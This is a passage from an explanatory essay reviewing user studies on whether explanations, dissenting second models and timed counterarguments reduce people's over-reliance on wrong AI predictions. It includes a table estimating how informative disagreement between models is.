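In both groups, people who saw explanations approved fewer women than people who saw only the predictions, so even those who recognised the bias tended to follow it. The law students had refused to deploy a biased model, but they didn't have to decide individual cases with its advice in front of them. When the researchers, as well as showing explanations, told the university group about the bias or about the link between universities and gender, participants noticed the unfairness more often and approved more women.

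If the bad evidence is missing, people may not notice. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people written reasoning for an AI model's moral judgements about images, one judgement per person. Some of the explanations lacked an important step. Of the people who read these, 39% reported an error, compared with 69% for self-contradictory explanations and 16% for sound ones. Average trust was 2.86 out of 7 when a step was missing and 3.23 when the reasoning was sound. Users who see only a mask over the hull have even fewer clues, because nothing in that mask shows that a second one was left out.

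### An argument for the opposite answer

All the masks discussed so far support the same prediction. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024), in *Dissenting Explanations*, showed people a second model that disagreed with the main one. The task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which were written by people who had seen only the hotel's name and website. Overall, the main model classified 87% of reviews correctly, and the second model 79%.

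The researchers chose 20 reviews on which the two models disagreed. The main model was wrong about eight of them. They divided 178 people into four groups, and everyone saw the main model's predictions:

- One group saw only the predictions.
- A second group also saw highlighted words that supported each prediction.
- A third group saw those words, followed by the other model's opposite prediction and the words supporting it.
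- A fourth group saw the words that counted for and against the prediction according to the main model alone.

People who saw the dissenting model followed the eight wrong predictions significantly less often than people who saw a single explanation (p < 0.001). They also reported the lowest trust. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

The steady accuracy suggests that people relied on the model less, but not that they knew when to rely on it. Reingold and colleagues take it as a sign that people had not simply started to reject correct predictions too. However, with eight wrong predictions and 12 correct ones, following the wrong ones 15 percentage points less often raises accuracy by six points, and following the correct ones ten points less often cancels that gain.

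The appendix to the 2023 version supports this reading. Reingold and colleagues asked another 45 people to judge the same reviews without any AI, and they were right 61% of the time, about as often as the main model. Their agreement with the model was 0.115, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.34 among people who saw one explanation, but those who saw the dissenting model agreed with the main model about as much as people without AI did. The two models seem to have largely offset each other's influence, leaving people to rely on their own judgement.

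The comparison with the fourth group suggests that the source of the opposing evidence matters. People who saw words for and against the prediction from one model followed its mistakes more often than those who saw two models disagree (p = 0.009). But only those who saw two models disagree were shown an opposite prediction, and no group saw that prediction without its explanation. Simply knowing that another model disagreed may therefore explain most of the difference.

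Reingold and colleagues had also expected people to follow wrong predictions more often with a single explanation than with no explanation, but they don't report such an increase. In a later experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people did follow an AI's predictions more often when these came with a neutrally worded explanation.

### Which kind of variety should lower misplaced trust

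Five masks for "boat" are not five independent pieces of evidence, because they all come from one model and share its mistakes. They reduce misplaced trust only if one of them shows bad evidence and the user recognises it, as a developer might with the tennis player's shorts. If someone selects only masks that show the right reasons, users won't see the one that reveals the problem. Showing that another model disagrees can make users cautious even if they can't tell good evidence from bad.

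Disagreement between classifiers is better for judging a particular prediction, while a complete set of masks from one classifier is better for judging the model. Suppose one classifier answers "boat" when it finds either a hull or water, and a second does so only when it finds a hull. On a photograph of an empty lake, the two disagree, and the user learns that the prediction is doubtful. The first classifier's own masks could all support the wrong answer. On a photograph of a boat on a lake, both classifiers answer "boat", and only the first classifier's water mask would show that it will fail elsewhere.

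A second model's disagreement is a useful warning only if it is more common when the main model is wrong. In the same paper, the main model got 38 of 320 test reviews wrong, or 12%. From the paper's results, we can estimate how often it was wrong when a second model disagreed. The researchers trained the second model in two ways, both of which let them increase the pressure to disagree.

| How the second model was trained | Reviews with disagreement | Main model wrong on those |
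|---|---|---|
| Penalty for agreeing, set to zero | 8.7% | 55% |
| Penalty for agreeing, at its highest | 16.6% | 26% |
| Extra weight on the main model's errors, set to zero | 8.7% | 39% |
| Extra weight on the main model's errors, at its highest | 14.9% | 32% |

Without any pressure, the main model was wrong three to five times as often as usual when there was disagreement. More pressure produced more disagreement but made each case less informative. A strong diversity term for masks has the same problem, because it can produce a new mask even when the model has no other basis for its prediction.

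Reingold and colleagues also describe how to produce dissent for almost any review. They add the review to the training data with the opposite label and train a new model. With 320 training reviews, this reversed the prediction 91% of the time, and the new models still classified 84% of test reviews correctly. Because the method can produce a counterargument to nearly every prediction, the existence of one is weak evidence that the prediction is wrong. A user who always sees one may learn to ignore it or to distrust everything.

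### Later tests of counterarguments

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested whether the timing of counterarguments matters. Each lay person answered 30 science questions and each doctor diagnosed 30 patients from descriptions, with advice from a simulated AI. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The study follows up on the idea of dissent rather than replicating it, because the AI kept its recommendation and only added one or two reasons why it might be wrong.

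Some participants saw these counterarguments only when their trust was above 8. When trust was that high, over-reliance was 10% to 23% lower than among people who never saw counterarguments, and final decisions were 8% to 20% more accurate. This is better evidence of well-placed caution than the hotel study provides, since people's decisions improved. But each group had only 20 or 30 people, and users have to keep reporting their trust because the researchers could not estimate it accurately from behaviour alone.

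Showing counterarguments every time helped less. With an overconfident AI, high-trust users who always saw counterarguments did worse than those who never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine counterarguments less closely when they always appear. In a separate test, a ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced over-reliance, without giving people any new information. Part of the benefit of a counterargument may therefore come from making people stop and think.

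The content of an explanation can matter too. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people solved mazes with an AI's help. When the AI's path went through a wall, highlighting that part of the path reduced over-reliance more than less conspicuous explanations did. A mask can't reveal an error this directly, because a photograph may contain a boat even if the water alone is enough for the model to predict one. But the result still supports choosing explanations by how easily they reveal a mistake, which for the boat classifier would mean showing the water mask first.
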